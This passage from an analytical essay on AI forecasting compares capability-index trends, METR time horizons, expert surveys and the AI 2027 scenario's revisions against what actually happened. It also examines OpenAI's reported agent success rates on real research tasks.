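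Epoch AI's scores for public models provide a partial check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal data. The rates below come from the later edition of the index.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 18 |
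| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16 |

Anthropic's public models improved faster, by a factor of 1.4 or 1.7 depending on which model is counted last, but OpenAI's did not. Some of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 took the record by less than one point. The record across all companies kept rising at about 14 points a year.

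A forecaster predicting the best public model therefore has little reason yet to double the slope. Future releases should help settle the question, because after six months a line rising 29 points a year is seven points above one rising 15, and Epoch AI's scores for the leading models of mid-2026 are uncertain by only about three points either way.

### What a point on the index means

The claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. This assumption is built into the logistic formula. In the invented example above, rises from 50 to 73 per cent, from 73 to 88 and from 88 to 95 each count as ten points, but nobody has shown that they are equal improvements. A different S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

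The shape of the trend also depends on the scale, not just on the choice of S-curve. Stretching the top half of the scale and changing the formula to compensate would leave every predicted score the same, but the trend over time would bend upwards where it had been straight. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the straight line depends partly on a preference for the simpler formula.

Time horizons show how much the choice matters. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score predicts METR's horizons fairly well through

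horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Under this formula, the average growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. The same models therefore show linear progress on the index chart and exponential progress on the horizon chart, and neither chart shows the true shape of progress in ability.

Stretching the scale does not change the order of the models, so findings that depend only on that order still hold. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed that score until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models were therefore more than five months ahead at that level, regardless of how the scale is stretched. The objection also weakens dated forecasts less than it weakens claims about speed. A forecaster needs a scale on which a line fitted to past scores predicts later ones, and Epoch AI tested this directly when it compared its eight curves.

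The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for. Researchers design new tests to separate the best current models, and dprkay suggests that this may bias the index towards straight lines. The choice of benchmarks could also produce a bend. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models gained most. If tests of this kind became more common from 2024, the index would have risen faster even if broader ability had not. The weights are somewhat arbitrary too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves almost doubles its influence.

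METR's time horizons can't settle this, because they also come mostly from software tasks that a program can grade. Recalculating the index from only the tests that existed before 2024 would keep the mix of subjects constant, but recent models have reached the ceiling on many of those tests.

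## Dated forecasts checked against what happened

Most of the hindcasts so far use trend lines drawn after the fact. Dated forecasts published in advance are a stricter test, and they make it possible to compare forecasters who extended a measured trend with experts who gave their own judgement. Both groups predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, but they did worse on longer forecasts and on what the systems would do outside the tests.

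### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace asked leading machine-learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. She received 352 replies. The median answer for each milestone is the year by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the researchers' predicted dates for AI milestones with what happened and was astonished by their accuracy. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did. He counted six milestones that came early and six that came late, which suggests the predictions had no general bias toward early or late dates.

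A strict count from Alexander's table is less favorable, with six milestones early, two on time and eight late. Three of the late ones missed by a year or less, but AI had not reached the other five, which include beating the best human players at StarCraft and Angry Birds. Two of the six early successes are doubtful because he leaves them unmarked in a second table. The remaining 16 milestones had not yet come due.

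Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones on his second list had been reached, all before the new median dates. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10 per cent chance of success so soon.

| Milestone | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
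| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Some of these things had already happened when the researchers predicted them, so a few respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. That can't explain the whole failure, because ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

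Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date, and the medians support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, including all six milestones he counted as early. In 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years away. A panel that keeps giving round numbers will look accurate whenever progress happens to match them.

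The wording of a question also changed the answers. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked instead when they could do so in every occupation, the median was 2138. This 77-year gap is larger than any shift caused by the choice of slope in the previous sections.

The 2016 survey also looks less accurate on harder milestones. Its respondents expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066, but OpenAI's models were producing important results on open problems by late 2026. The 2022 respondents came much closer,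 with median forecasts of 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for the theorems.

Still, the surveys covered abilities for which nobody had a trend line to extend. The researchers gave a date for when AI would be able to write a history essay, which no series of measurements in 2016 would have provided.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters who had recent measurements did better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict benchmark scores and other outcomes for the end of that year. Of the 421 participants, 73 per cent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the results.

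| Measure | Known at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer-security challenges (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
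| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores zero and human experts score about one. The first two starting scores and the FrontierMath starting score include results from OpenAI's o3 announcement, which some people had not considered when they answered.

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen people. Some had described the tasks as hard without extending the existing trend, and others had expected companies not to publicize good scores because a model skilled at breaking into computers might attract regulators. A plain extrapolation would have avoided both mistakes.

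On SWE-bench Verified, however, Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curve gave a central forecast only one point below the survey's median, and both were too high. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the questions were faulty, so it doubted that these had held scores down. OpenAI found more faults than that in its audit, so the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark's quality more than the models' ability.

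Revenue was the most striking miss, because the respondents were unusually optimistic and still predicted only half the true figure. The question gave them a revenue figure of $4.7 billion from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the $4.7 billion they were shown, whereas revenue grew 4.75-fold during 2025. The starting figure was therefore too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth by a factor of 1.40. If respondents multiplied the number they were shown, each mistake caused about half of the error.

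They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and biology experts made the same mistake.

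The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared superforecasters with specialists in AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but neither group had expected it, just as Steinhardt's forecasters had not expected the jump in AI performance on school contest mathematics.

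The AI Digest results can't show whose longer-term view is right. Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about what high scores imply, and so differ by decades on when AI will surpass human workers. A good record also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's next predictions will hold up. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents, but within two months she thought her January 2026 forecast of time horizons was much too low.

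### Extending the time horizon

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic who had helped create AlphaGo Zero, made a bolder extrapolation in a blog post titled *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts in many industries before the end of that year.

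METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was then 137 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. At the old doubling rate, a model would have reached eight hours in August 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was already well past that in March, so the first prediction came true early, though only at a 50 per cent success rate. The prediction about experts is harder to judge because people can disagree about what counts as "many industries".

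A faster version of the same forecast had already failed. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found fairly convincing arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which could have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. The actual horizon was less than a third of that. He estimated that it had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024. His next forecast was too low. According to the newsletter thezvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

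### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027.

The authors' timing model gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then n doublings take

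T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

For example, if T is four months and r is 0.9, any number of doublings takes less than 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The table starts in August 2025 from the later estimate of GPT-5's horizon, 214 minutes.

| Length of task | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | June 2027 | Late January 2027 |
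| One year of work | August 2028 | August 2027 |

The choice moves the date for a month of work less than five months earlier, and the date for a year of work twelve months earlier. Noisy measurements would hardly distinguish the two curves over the first few doublings, but nearly everything dramatic in the scenario depends on which curve is right.

Errors in the calculation mattered even more. After criticism from the blogger titotal and from Peter Johnson, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded that the model contained several outright mistakes. Correcting them delayed one version's median date for a superhuman programmer by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, without any new evidence about AI.

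In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. Overall, measured quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the estimated pace to about 75 per cent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own forecasts, and the result depended on how they averaged them. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was already 75 per cent of the scenario's pace in February and the median 84 per cent, though they considered this a worse guide. At 65 per cent of the pace, the scenario's events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 per cent, from roughly the summer of 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push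 these dates later unless AI sped up the research enough to compensate.

Their own forecasts changed a lot during this period. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
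|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, by Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, by Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, by Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026, by all the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

Part of the April change came from new measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he had also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change came from his judgement rather than the trend line, and it removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or more than six months at his new rate.

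By August the group said that its reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, they extrapolate the speed-up minus one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling makes them twice as fast and the next makes them three times as fast. The speed-up is closer to what they want to predict, but companies have published few reliable measurements of it.

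METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest revision. If that assessment is right, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* was five months ahead of the scenario. The July comparison, which found progress running behind the scenario, covered scores, revenue and similar outcomes, while the November one covered only how much AI helps to build better AI. Both results could hold if AI gives researchers more help at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed.

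All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Much of their confidence rests on METR's heavily redacted report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Still, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

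Figures from OpenAI give less support for a sudden change. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company's internal version of the capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025. That is not far above Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the industry. The two indexes use different tests, but these figures don't show a doubling of speed.

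### Success at real research work

OpenAI has also published records of how often its agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. Unlike benchmark problems, these are jobs that somebody needed done. It reported that from March to October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

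These rates are far below what the benchmark lines imply. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. METR-style horizons calculated from capability scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecast horizons did.

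As a rough check, the table below shows METR's logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's published rates for the two groups of tasks, with tasks in the first group treated as 2.8 hours long and those in the second as 5.7.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80 per cent agrees with Naam's partly by luck, because he adjusted the data and this calculation uses them unadjusted. The calculation also extrapolates the curve well below the shortest tasks used to fit it. Even so, real work has barely improved at 80 per cent, as Naam argues, while at 50 per cent the horizon has doubled faster than METR's long-run trend of 207 days, though from a much lower starting point.

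The difference is likely because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach an overall success rate of 80 per cent. Its 80 per cent horizon would then be short and grow slowly even while it was becoming much better at long tasks. Naam tries to adjust for this effect and finds that the uncertainty does not change his main conclusions. But the uncertainty does make the 80 per cent horizon a fragile measure of how fast agents are improving.

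Much of the remaining gap probably comes from whose work is being timed. METR's task lengths come from people new to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own systems, dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by METR's 5 to 18 leaves a factor of roughly two to seven. That is between one and three doublings, or a delay of perhaps four months to a year at the benchmark's recent pace.

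The two sets of tasks were also selected differently. METR wrote in January that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might do within one or two years. It tries to keep them equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that selection bias is possible. Its suite may therefore contain too many tasks on which progress is about to be quick. At OpenAI, researchers choose what to delegate to agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement. They may have stopped delegating jobs that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate, or begun delegating harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

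METR and OpenAI also define success differently. A program scores METR's original tasks. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether the work had succeeded and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. It also recorded whether a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, so counting the assisted tasks makes the success rate more than double the rate for unaided work. Counting them may be reasonable for a company that wants to save its researchers' time, but not for someone forecasting AI that runs without people.

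A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of requests to write code for running finished models. In a more extreme example from outside software, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer. Extrapolating a time horizon only makes sense where a task's length predicts its difficulty for a model.

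The agents are useful despite their low success rates, because a researcher can start several and discard the failures. By October the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Those answers are stated preferences from people whose employer sells the product, but they fit the pattern of the 2025 survey, in which revenue exceeded even the optimists' forecasts.

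The agents did worst when a task had no clear end point. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents had proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trials on poor or synthetic data. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. The verdicts may be somewhat harsh, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But the unspent money suggests that the agents stopped looking for a better approach while they still had the budget to try one, and did not simply run out of time.
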